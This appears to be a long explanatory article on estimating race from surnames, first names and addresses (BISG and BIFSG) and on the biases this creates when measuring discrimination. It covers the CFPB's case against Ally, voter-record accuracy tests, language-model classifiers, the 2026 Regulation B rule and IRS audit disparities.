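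An address can also lower the probability estimated from a surname. In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of a person named Smith in California. About 6% of Black adults live in California, compared with 8% of white adults and 28% of Hispanic adults, so this person's probability of being Black falls from 22% to 17%. In practice, the bureau used block groups where it could, and tracts or ZIP code areas where it couldn't.

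The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. For example, it assumes that Black Americans called Jones are no more likely than other Black Americans to live in a particular neighbourhood. Xin and colleagues think this is often implausible because relatives who share a surname may live near each other.

A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. It multiplies each group's product by the share of that group with the person's first name. If the first name in the example is three times as common among Black Americans as in the other groups, the Black product rises from 240 to 720 and the probability from 75% to 90%. BIFSG also assumes that first names are unrelated to surnames and addresses within each race. This assumption could fail if richer and poorer parents of the same race choose different names, because they also tend to live in different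 places.

### The case against Ally

Car lenders are not allowed to ask applicants about race, so the CFPB and the Department of Justice had no racial data when they investigated Ally, one of the largest US car finance companies.

Ally bought loan contracts from more than 12,000 dealers. For each customer it set a minimum interest rate based on risk, and the dealer could then charge up to 2.5 percentage points more, or 2 points on longer loans and loans to the riskiest borrowers. Dealers could therefore charge two equally risky customers different rates, and they had an incentive to charge higher rates because Ally paid them out of the extra interest.

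The two agencies estimated borrowers' race with BISG and examined the markups on more than 800,000 contracts from April 2011 to March 2012. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers paid 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid 0.22 points more. The agencies estimated that about 100,000 Black borrowers had paid more than the average white markup by the end of 2013, at a cost of more than $300 each over the life of the loan.

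In December 2013, the agencies ordered Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. The CFPB called it the federal government's largest car-loan discrimination settlement and said Ally had harmed more than 235,000 borrowers, so the $80 million came to about $340 each. Ally also had to monitor its dealers' markups or stop letting dealers set them. It accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, but American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* reported that it publicly denied the allegations. Legal Newsline's *Ally Financial pays $80 million to consumers over discriminatory practices allegations* reported that the money eventually reached borrowers. The bureau brought similar cases against other car lenders until 2016.

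Paying the borrowers was harder to justify than measuring the gap. An estimate of the average markup can be accurate even if nobody knows which borrowers are Black, but a cheque has to go to a particular person. In Law360's *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), consultants objected that the bureau would contact many people who were not Black, Hispanic or Asian. They were right that this would happen, because even calibrated probabilities don't show which individuals belong to a group. The regulators could tolerate some payments to the wrong people to reach the right ones, but using BISG this way goes beyond describing groups, which Dong and Wang call imputation.

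### What the bureau's own test found

The CFPB published its method in 2014, together with a test on mortgages, for which lenders do record race. It began with 216,798 applications and dropped 12% of them, almost all because the surname was not on the census list. (Elliott and colleagues had kept such people in their study and given them the racial make-up of Americans with unlisted names.)

BISG was good at ranking the remaining applicants. In 95% of cases, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race. The figure was 87% using surnames alone and 90% using addresses alone. But the method was almost useless for American Indians. It gave five applicants a probability of 90% or more of being American Indian, and all five had reported that they were white.

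The probabilities can rank applicants well and still be inaccurate. The table compares the number of Black applicants implied by the probabilities with the number who reported being Black.

| Estimated probability of being Black | Applicants | Black applicants expected | Black applicants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 170,475 | 3,246 | 2,407 |
| 20% to 50% | 10,246 | 3,276 | 2,370 |
| 50% to 80% | 4,504 | 2,899 | 2,464 |
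| 80% or more | 5,210 | 4,841 | 4,630 |
| Total | 190,435 | 14,262 | 11,871 |

Adding up the probabilities overcounted Black applicants by 20%. The bureau suggested this was because its probabilities described the general population, in which 12% of adults were Black, while about 6% of mortgage applicants were.

Suppose an analyst uses a cut-off and labels everyone in the table with a probability of at least 80% as Black. Of those labels, 89% are correct, but they cover only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39%. The bureau advised against cut-offs for this reason and used the probabilities directly.

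### The attack by lenders and Congress

Car dealers and lenders attacked the method as soon as the bureau used it. Their main evidence came from a 2014 study for the industry by the economists Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane. They couldn't reproduce the bureau's estimates from its published code, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). NADA, the car dealers' association, publicised their finding that the method overestimated the number of African-Americans by 41%. It also complained that the bureau ignored legitimate reasons for different prices, such as a discount to match a competitor's offer.

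If an overcount of 41% applied to Ally, the number of Black borrowers harmed would have been about 71,000 rather than 100,000. But the overcount doesn't show that the bureau exaggerated the gap in markups, because counting white borrowers as Black would by itself shrink the gap. The complaint about discounts is more relevant to the gap, if white customers more often arrived with a competing offer. The bureau said in the order that it had considered Ally's explanations and found the evidence for them inadequate.

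The House Financial Services Committee published its own report on the dispute in 2015, and critics continued to question whether estimated race could justify penalties of this size. In May 2018, Congress and the president cancelled a bureau bulletin warning lenders like Ally that they would be held responsible for discriminatory markups. The resolution left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation unchanged, and didn't bar regulators from using BISG.

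### Why an estimated gap can be too large or too small

Mortgages provide better evidence on the gap because researchers can calculate it with both reported race and BISG. Baines and Courchane did this, as did Zhang (2018) in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*. Zhang worked at another federal bank regulator and had no obvious reason to favour the lenders. According to Xin and colleagues, both studies found that BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. Zhang also found that BISG predicted reported race better than the alternatives based on surname or address, so even the best available predictor of race can exaggerate a disparity.

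Jiahao Chen and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. BISG gives high probabilities of being Black mostly to people in segregated Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer than the places where other Black people live. Comparing them with people in overwhelmingly white neighbourhoods partly measures the difference between poor and rich areas. If a lender treats Black and white applicants from the same area differently, that separately affects the estimate and can push it in the other direction.

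How much each effect matters depends on what the analyst does with the probabilities. There are two common ways to compare averages:

- With a cut-off, the analyst labels everyone above a certain probability as a member of the group, drops the people who can't be placed, and compares the averages of the labelled groups.
- With fractional counting, each person counts towards every group in proportion to the probabilities, so the average for a group is the sum of (probability × outcome) divided by the sum of the probabilities.

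A third option is regression, in which the analyst fits a line showing how the outcome changes as the probability of being Black rises, then calculates the difference between 0% and 100%. Zhang assumed that the CFPB did something like this, which is consistent with the statement in the Ally order that the agencies used the probabilities "directly" in their models.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of three areas that are 90%, 50% and 10% Black, and the rest of the applicants in each are white. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume surnames provide no information, so everyone's probability of being Black is the area's Black share. In one scenario, the lender approves 60% of applicants in the first area, 75% in the second and 90% in the third, regardless of race. In the other, it approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants wherever they live. The table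 shows each method's estimate of the gap in approval rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Approval depends on area | Approval depends on race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Cut-off at 80% | 30.0 | 16.0 |
| Fractional counting | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| Regression | 37.5 | 20.0 |

When approval depends on the area, fractional counting gives the correct gap. The cut-off almost doubles the gap because it drops the mixed area and compares only the poorest with the richest. Regression is even less accurate because it attributes the whole difference between areas to race, then extends the line to areas that are entirely Black or entirely white.

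When approval depends on race, fractional counting underestimates the gap by more than half. Each area's white applicants raise the average approval rate for the Black group, and its Black applicants lower the average for the white group. Regression estimates the gap correctly in this case.

The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both scenarios, so the errors come only from how each method uses them. Predicting race more accurately would shrink the errors, but an analyst who has only BISG probabilities can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth. This is a reason to report a range of possible gaps, as some researchers now do.

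*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loan applications on the marketplace Lendio. Fractional counting found a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points when the researchers estimated race with BISG, and 2.3 points when they estimated it from images. The image-based labels also contain errors, but the difference is in the direction the example predicts. Fractional counting can also overstate a gap if a lender favours minority applicants over white applicants from the same area.

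Chen and colleagues found that estimates that use a cut-off also vary greatly with the cut-off chosen. This is a serious weakness in a legal dispute, since each side can pick the cut-off that suits it.

### A proposal for a consistent estimator

Fisher and his co-authors, who work with the New York company Stratyfy, want a consistent method, meaning one whose estimate approaches the true gap as the number of loans grows. Neither cut-offs nor fractional counting can guarantee this under realistic conditions. With fractional counting, adding more loans would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its error.

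They proved that regression is consistent under two main conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated for the people who actually apply, and surname and address must have no connection with the lender's decision once race is known. The second condition holds in the right-hand column of the table, where regression finds the true gap, but not in the left-hand column. In an earlier simulation that they discuss, regression also measured the gap correctly when the lender added a fee because of race, but not when it based the fee on the income of the applicant's neighbourhood.

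Most real lenders consider income, which varies between neighbourhoods, so the second condition will often fail. Fisher and colleagues suggest leaving out the address and estimating race from the surname alone. In the left-hand scenario, people of the same race would be spread over the three areas in the same proportions whatever their surname, so a regression on surnames would find the true gap of 16 points. Fisher and colleagues also adjust the starting probabilities for the racial make-up of people at the applicant's income level, to improve calibration.

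The researchers tested the approach on partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, measuring the Black approval rate as a percentage of the white one. The typical error fell from 10.6 percentage points with ordinary fractional counting to 2.2 with their approach. The starting probabilities also differed between the two, so regression may account for only part of the improvement.

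Estimates of race are less accurate without the address. In the CFPB's mortgage test, the correlation between estimated and reported race for Black applicants was 0.70 with BISG, which uses both surname and address, but only 0.40 with surnames alone. By a rough calculation, a regression using surnames alone would need about three times as many loans to measure the gap between Black and other applicants with the same precision. A company with 800,000 contracts, like Ally, has enough loans for this, but an audit of a single dealer probably would not.

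Surnames can also be related to loan decisions within a racial group. Chinese and Filipino Americans mostly have different surnames, and if their incomes differ too, surnames are correlated with finances among Asian applicants. The same problem arises if a lender reacts to the name itself, for instance by turning down Black applicants only when it infers from their surnames that they are Black. The regression on surnames is therefore most convincing when the people who may be discriminating meet the customer, as car dealers usually do.

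### The 2026 change in federal law

The case against Ally was mainly about the effect of a policy. Regulators said that Ally let dealers set markups and paid them for it, that minority borrowers paid more as a result, and that no legitimate business need justified the policy. They didn't have to show that Ally's managers wanted this result. Lawyers call this disparate impact liability, and the CFPB's credit regulation, Regulation B, had recognised it since 1977.

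The CFPB no longer recognizes disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its rule, published on April 22, 2026, and in force since July 21, states that the act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face and only have unequal effects. Most of the about 64,500 comments on the rule opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau expects lenders to save on compliance but had no data to estimate how much, and it accepted that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

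Intentional discrimination remains illegal, even when a lender disguises it with a neutral criterion, such as rejecting certain ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants. BISG remains legal to use, but under this rule a gap estimated with it is no longer enough to establish illegal discrimination, even if the estimate is accurate and the lender can't justify the policy behind the gap. A federal regulator would need evidence that the lender meant to treat people differently, and an average markup can at most be part of that evidence.

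The Fair Housing Act still covers unequal effects in mortgage lending, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and some state laws cover them for other loans, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Federal protection therefore remains mainly for mortgages, where regulators least need BISG because lenders already record race. For car loans and credit cards, such cases now depend largely on the states. The 2026 rule also keeps the general ban on asking applicants about race, so car lenders still can't collect the data that would show whether their loans have unequal effects by race, and they have less reason to estimate it.

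Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers brought a second case in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), one of the groups representing them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

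The main dispute is over what the 1970s statute means. The NCLC argues that Congress deliberately modelled it on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted liability for effects, and that regulators of both parties read it that way for 50 years. The CFPB says the text takes priority over that history. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the statute lacks the wording that usually supports such liability, and thinks the current Supreme Court might well agree with the bureau.

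### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

While the federal government has retreated, some states have turned to estimated race in regulating insurance. Insurers increasingly use outside consumer data and predictive models to set prices, and state regulators want them to check whether the results are unfair to particular groups. Most insurers don't have records of their customers' race, but Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing framework under a 2021 law and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 both allow for the possibility that insurers will infer it using accepted statistical methods.

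The problem with addresses is worse in insurance, because car insurers often set prices partly by location. Suppose two ZIP codes have the same number of drivers, all of them Black or white. Drivers pay $1,200 in the first, which is 90% Black, and $1,000 in the second, which is 10% Black. Black drivers then pay $1,180 on average and white drivers $1,020, a gap of $160. If surnames don't change the result, an auditor who assigns each driver the more likely race will label everyone in the first ZIP code Black and everyone in the second white, and will measure a gap of $200.

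An auditor who wants to know only how location affects prices can average the location charges for each racial group without labelling anyone, as Franchi and colleagues did with exposure to police cars. This gives the correct gap of $160 if the insurer's customers have the same racial make-up as their neighbours. The auditor needs to estimate each customer's race only when the insurer also charges neighbours different prices, for example because of their credit history.

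## Race estimates checked against voter records

To find out how often BISG is wrong, researchers need people whose name, address and self-reported race are all on record. The CFPB used mortgage applicants, but many later tests use the voter registration lists of Florida and North Carolina. Both states ask people their race when they register and publish the answers with names and addresses, which few other states do.

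### Whom the lists leave out

Some voters skip the race question. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) used voter lists in which race was missing for 3% of Florida's 15.0 million voters and 9% of North Carolina's 7.2 million. In the North Carolina file that Dong and colleagues used, it was missing for about a quarter of voters. Testing the estimates on voters who answered can't show how good they are for those who didn't.

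Voter records leave out people who aren't registered, including everyone who isn't a US citizen. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, point out that registered voters are older and more settled than adults overall, and that a few southern states can't represent naming patterns across the country.

Researchers often narrow the test further. Chalavadi and colleagues left out multiracial voters, and Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, sampled only white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. A program can therefore score well without being tested on the people who are hardest to classify.

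### Who gets the wrong label

Chalavadi and colleagues, who work for the company aequumAI, trained a model on names and neighbourhood census figures. They tested it on 981,288 voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina whose records they had kept out of the training data. The model labelled 88.8% of them correctly. It labelled 17.8% of the non-white voters as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG. (An earlier version of the paper gave 41.8% for BISG, which the researchers withdrew because it came from a different test.)

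However, the model correctly identified only 3.4% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, who were about 0.5% of the test voters, and 3.8% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. It mostly misclassified people in small groups as members of large ones. Of the 26,130 voters in the catch-all category "Other", which included American Indians and Alaska Natives, it labelled half as white and nearly a quarter as Black. Poor training labels are part of the problem, since Florida and Georgia put Pacific Islanders in the same category as Asians.

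Errors about larger groups depend on where people live. According to Dasanaike, the political scientists Argyle and Barber found in 2024 that BISG is more likely to label members of minorities as white if their neighbourhood is wealthier, more educated or more politically active. This follows from how BISG uses addresses. Suppose a Black American is a fifth as likely as a white American to live in a particular rich suburb. BISG then gives a resident called Smith only about a 5% probability of being Black. That may be correct for the suburb's Smiths as a group, but anyone who labels each of them with the most likely race will mislabel every Black Smith there.

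Dasanaike repeated the analysis in Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina and again found that BISG labelled more Black voters as white in richer and more educated areas. The results for political activity were less consistent. In Alabama and South Carolina, BISG was less likely to label Black voters as white in areas with high turnout, because Black areas with high turnout in those states are mostly racially homogeneous, and BISG works well in such areas.

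### Why the errors do not cancel out

Black voters labelled white and white voters labelled Black often don't balance out, even in a simple count. When Chasalow and colleagues gave each Florida voter the most likely race according to BISG, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

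Even errors that balance perfectly in a count will distort a comparison between groups. Xin and colleagues show that the average for the people given a label is a mixture of the true group averages. With two groups,

average for people labelled Black = (*b* × Black average + *w* × white average) ÷ (*b* + *w*)

where *b* is the number of Black people with that label and *w* the number of white people with it. The formula assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their own group.

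Suppose 1,000 Black drivers pay an average of $110 a month for insurance and 2,000 white drivers pay an average of $100. A program labels 200 of the Black drivers as white and 200 of the white drivers as Black, so its total for each group is still correct. The table shows the average price each set of drivers pays, first if the mislabelled drivers are typical of their group and then if they pay prices closer to those of their neighbours.

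| Drivers | Number | Errors unrelated to price | Errors related to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 800 | $110 | $113 |
| Black, labelled white | 200 | $110 | $98 |
| White, labelled Black | 200 | $100 | $109 |
| White, labelled white | 1,800 | $100 | $99 |
| True gap | | $10 | $10 |
| Measured gap | | $7 | $13.30 |

In the first case, both kinds of error shrink the gap. Chasalow and colleagues proved that within a single area the gap shrinks by the sum of the two error shares, provided that the outcome is unrelated to names among people of the same race. Here 20% of the drivers labelled Black are white and 10% of those labelled white are Black, so the gap shrinks by 30%.

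In the second case, the mislabelled Black drivers live in cheap, mostly white areas and the mislabelled white drivers live in expensive, mostly Black ones. The program has partly sorted drivers by area instead of race, so the measured gap is a third too large.

### Car insurance prices in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues looked for both effects in the records of 1.85 million voters from 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. They estimated each voter's race with BIFSG, which adds first names to BISG, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. The program labelled about 65% of the voters who had reported being Black as Black and 32% as white. It labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. Xin and colleagues call the errors in the two directions "comparatively balanced", but the first number is 1.7 times the second.

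The researchers had no record of what any voter paid for car insurance. They assigned each voter the average monthly price for someone of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, taken from a comparison website. The prices were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Price differences between racial groups could therefore come only from location, age and gender, so the study tests a measurement method and doesn't show how insurers treat individual customers.

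To isolate the effect of mixing groups, they first replaced each voter's price with the average for the voter's reported race and compared those averages across the estimated labels. They then repeated the comparison with the original prices. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than white voters. The last two columns adjust for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

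| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race | Reported race, adjusted | Estimated race, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Mixing alone shrank every gap, and would have reduced the Black gap by 36%. But with the original prices, estimated race made the Black gap 29% too large and the Asian and Hispanic gaps too small. The adjustments brought the other groups' estimates close to the true figures but left the Black gap 31% too large.

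Xin and colleagues traced the difference to errors that vary with the racial make-up of each ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the statewide share, the program's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. The errors were still related to prices after the researchers accounted for the area's racial make-up and wealth. This is a hard test for BIFSG because the prices and the labels both depend on location. In a study of an outcome that varies little between neighbourhoods, the shrinkage would probably be the larger effect.

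### Attempts at repair

Argyle and Barber tried to correct BISG's errors with a second program that also used income, education, party registration, voting history and political donations. Chalavadi and colleagues report that this reduced the share of Black voters who were mislabeled from 33.5% to 23.1%. But a car lender doesn't know its customers' party or voting history, so the correction works mainly for the lists its designers tested it on.

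In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2024) examined BISG's assumption that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. They give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. To measure the error this assumption causes, they calculated BISG's inputs from the voter lists themselves, which ruled out other sources of error. The estimated statewide totals for Florida were within about 2% of the actual figures for every group. The county estimates were much less accurate, and in nearly half of the counties BISG undercounted Hispanic voters by at least a quarter.

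Their repair, called raking, uses two more sources. Voter lists show how many people have each surname in each county, even in states that don't record race, and a Census Bureau survey estimates the racial make-up of each state's voters. The program starts with BISG's estimate of how many people of each race have a given surname in a given county. It scales the estimates for each race to match that race's state total, then scales the estimates for each surname and county to match the number of voters there. The second step changes the race totals, so the program repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

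In Florida in 2020, raking cut the average error in estimated group sizes from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%. This comparison favours raking somewhat, because the researchers selected voters so that the lists matched the survey's racial totals. Raking gives everyone with the same surname in the same county the same probabilities, so it can't correct an error that depends on whether a Black voter named Smith lives in the rich or the poor part of the county.

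BISG also requires a surname table that few countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues developed a method, lBISG, that instead needs only a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. It scores every surname by how closely it resembles the names on each list and sorts similar surnames into clusters. It then compares where the people in each cluster live with where each racial group lives. If a cluster is common mainly in places with many Hispanic residents, the method infers that many Hispanic people have names of that type.

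The comparison with geography is necessary because the lists are unreliable by themselves. For example, the language model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, and only 17% of Floridians with a surname on the list were Asian.

The researchers tested lBISG on a million voters from each state. It ranked white voters in both states, and Hispanic voters in Florida, almost as well as BISG, but it did worse for Black voters and especially for Asian voters. The researchers also used both methods to estimate the share of Democrats in each racial group in each county. For Black voters, the typical error with lBISG was 0.4 points larger than with BISG in Florida and 1.0 point smaller in North Carolina. For Asian voters, the typical error with lBISG was larger in both states. These results support using lBISG where no surname table exists, but give little reason to replace BISG where one does.

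Dasanaike instead told language models that they were experts in American names, gave them a voter's full name and county, and asked for one racial category. Ordinary BISG uses only the surname and address, so comparing it with these models puts it at a disadvantage. With first and middle names added, BISG correctly classified about 78% of voters in racially balanced samples from Florida and North Carolina, compared with about 84% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The share of Black voters identified correctly was about 15 percentage points higher with Gemini, while the share of white voters was somewhat lower.

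The models' advantage over BISG also held in Alabama and South Carolina, which don't post their voter lists publicly. This is evidence that the models weren't just reproducing answers from voter lists in their training data.

The model also reduced the income-related error for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. There, the link between a neighbourhood's income and a Black resident's chance of being labelled "white" was about half as strong as with BISG. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG relies heavily on the address, while a language model can use first and middle names. In Florida, however, the link was slightly stronger than with BISG. The model also brought no general improvement for Hispanic voters, because those with names that resemble white Americans' names tend to live in richer areas. That pattern is a problem for any method that relies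 on names.

Whether these labels are good enough depends on the outcome being studied. In Florida and North Carolina, estimates of racial gaps based on them were off by about 2 percentage points on average for turnout and for living in a high-income area, but by about 11 points for Democratic registration. BIRDiE, a statistical correction for BISG, was more accurate for party registration and less accurate for the other two outcomes.

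### Language models and the objections to direct recognition

BISG already estimates people's race without asking them, so using a language model doesn't introduce the objection about consent. It does bring back other problems that BISG partly avoids. Anyone can recalculate a BISG probability from published tables and see why it is high or low, which isn't possible with a language model's one-word answer. Small changes in how researchers run the model can also change its answers drastically. With its reasoning setting on high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a racially balanced sample as white and was right for only 33%. With reasoning switched off, it was right for 73%.

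One-word answers also discard the probabilities that help prevent undercounting. Some models provide probabilities, but GPT-4o's were less well calibrated than BISG's. Dasanaike trained a small additional program to produce better probabilities, but the ranges calculated from them contained the true racial gap in only 5 of 12 comparisons on turnout and neighbourhood income, and in none of the 6 on party registration.

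Language models make the surveillance objection much stronger. BISG works only for groups in a government's tables, but language models can guess membership of any group with distinctive names. Gemini correctly identified the religious sect of 66.5% of a sample of Lebanese voters from seven sects, and of 97.2% of the Armenian Orthodox voters among them. The technique is also cheap. Dasanaike spent a few cents to have Gemini label 1,200 American names, then used the labels to train a very small model that could run on a researcher's own computer. That model classified 75.7% of a Florida sample correctly. Running a model locally keeps names and addresses from a technology company, but it also means that no company can refuse to help a government find members of a persecuted sect.

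Unlike many tests of face classifiers, these tests have the advantage of comparing the model's answers with self-reported race. Using a language model may be justified in a US study that reports only totals if a check against self-reported race shows that the model measures the gap being studied better than BISG does. Higher accuracy alone is a weak reason to give up BISG's published tables and probabilities.

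### Race records that arrive late

Sometimes the true records exist but haven't reached the researcher yet. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. For 73% of them, race entered the shared database later than it could have, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. The delay could come from the patient, the practice or the transfer of data. The study excluded patients whose race never became available in a usable form.

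The researchers then reconstructed what an auditor would have seen right after the first quarter of 2018, when race was available for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients they could study. They compared those early figures with figures for the same quarter once every patient's race was known. The early figures were too low for most conditions and tests, because patients whose race became known later were older, less healthy and visited the doctor more often. For example, the early figures understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a standard diabetes blood test by 5.6 percentage points.

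Unlike mislabelling, this kind of error partly cancels out in comparisons between groups, because the early figures were too low for nearly every group. For the diabetes test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but only 1.3 points in the gap between two groups. The errors cancel less reliably in smaller populations. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points.

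Gosciak and colleagues used BIFSG to estimate patients' race and ethnicity while the records were missing. It gave a randomly chosen Hispanic patient a higher probability of being Hispanic than a randomly chosen non-Hispanic patient about 94% of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was 67.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The estimates did not significantly reduce the errors in measured disparities across all the health outcomes.

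The researchers recommend finding out what causes the delays and shortening them. A health agency can also mark its early figures as provisional and recalculate them when the records arrive.

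## Racial disparity in US tax audits without race data

In the lending example, fractional counting and regression gave very different gaps from the same race probabilities, and an analyst without race data could not tell which was closer to the truth. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) proved that under two conditions the true gap lies between the two estimates, then used this result to study audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

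The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race or obtain it from other agencies. The research team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, had records of about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They used BIFSG to estimate each filer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group. For married couples filing jointly, they used the person listed first. About 27% of returns lacked at least one of the three inputs, so the team used the rest.

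### Why the true gap lies between two estimates

Let *B* be 1 for a Black filer and 0 for anyone else, let *b* be the estimated probability that the filer is Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. The covariance of two quantities, written cov, is positive if they tend to rise together. The variance, written var, measures how much one quantity varies. If the probabilities are calibrated, the true gap in audit rates and the two estimates of it are:

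true gap = cov(*Y*, *B*) ÷ var(*B*)

fractional estimate = cov(*Y*, *b*) ÷ var(*B*)

regression estimate = cov(*Y*, *b*) ÷ var(*b*)

The regression estimate is the slope of the fitted line. Splitting each covariance into the part within groups of people and the part between the groups' averages shows the errors.

Start by grouping people who have the same *b*. Because the probabilities are calibrated, each group's average of *B* is simply *b*. The part between groups is therefore cov(*Y*, *b*), and cov(*Y*, *B*) equals cov(*Y*, *b*) plus the average covariance within groups. Dividing by var(*B*) and rearranging gives:

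fractional estimate = true gap − [average cov(*Y*, *B*) among people with the same *b*] ÷ var(*B*)

Now group people by race and split cov(*Y*, *b*). The two groups' audit rates differ by the true gap, and their average probabilities differ by var(*b*) ÷ var(*B*). The part between groups is the product of these two differences and var(*B*), which is the true gap × var(*b*). Dividing by var(*b*) gives:

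regression estimate = true gap + [average cov(*Y*, *b*) among people of the same race] ÷ var(*b*)

The fractional estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others who have the same estimated probability. The regression estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, audits become more common as the estimated probability rises. If both are true, the true gap lies between the estimates. (If both covariances are negative, it still does, but the fractional estimate is the higher one.)

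Suppose there are 2,000 filers, half of them with an 80% probability of being Black and half with a 20% probability.

| Probability of being Black | Black filers | Black filers audited | Other filers | Other filers audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| 20% | 200 | 6 (3%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |

The IRS audits 3.8% of the Black filers and 1.2% of the others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. An analyst without race data sees only 36 audits among the filers with an 80% probability of being Black and 14 among those with a 20% probability. Fractional counting gives a gap of 1.3 points and regression gives 3.7, and the true gap lies between these estimates.

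The method fails if the covariances have opposite signs. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black filers and 1% of other filers in the top row, and 4% and 2% in the bottom row. The true gap is 1.4 percentage points, but fractional counting gives 0.1 and regression gives 0.3. Both estimates are too low, and the analyst would have no warning.

### Testing the conditions with recorded race

There were reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim tax credits for children may face a higher risk of audit. Names and addresses don't fully capture this difference, so Black taxpayers would probably face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Some research also finds that Black Americans with distinctively Black names are poorer on average, and the IRS audits some low-income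 groups more heavily.

To check the signs of the two covariances, Treasury economists matched tax returns to North Carolina voter records by name and address. Among about 1.6 million matched taxpayers, both covariances were positive and statistically significant. Six other states gave similar results, although their voter records were from 2023 and far fewer people matched.

The regression estimate may not be a true upper limit for one group, people who did not claim the main tax credit for low-paid workers, because the covariance within each race was close to zero among them.

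The researchers also compared the probabilities with recorded race and found them roughly calibrated overall, but somewhat too low for people who claimed the credit. Correcting the probabilities with the North Carolina data widened the range a little, and using addresses alone widened it more. The lower end never came near zero.

### How large the gap was

The estimated 2014 audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else using fractional counting, and 1.71% and 0.36% using regression. The gap was therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 were similar.

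In the matched North Carolina sample, weighted to resemble US taxpayers, the gap based on recorded race was 1.28 points. This suggests the national gap was in the upper part of the range, though even after weighting, registered voters in one state can't fully represent the country's taxpayers.

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount that exceeds the tax someone owes. The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed the EITC and 0.31% of everyone else.

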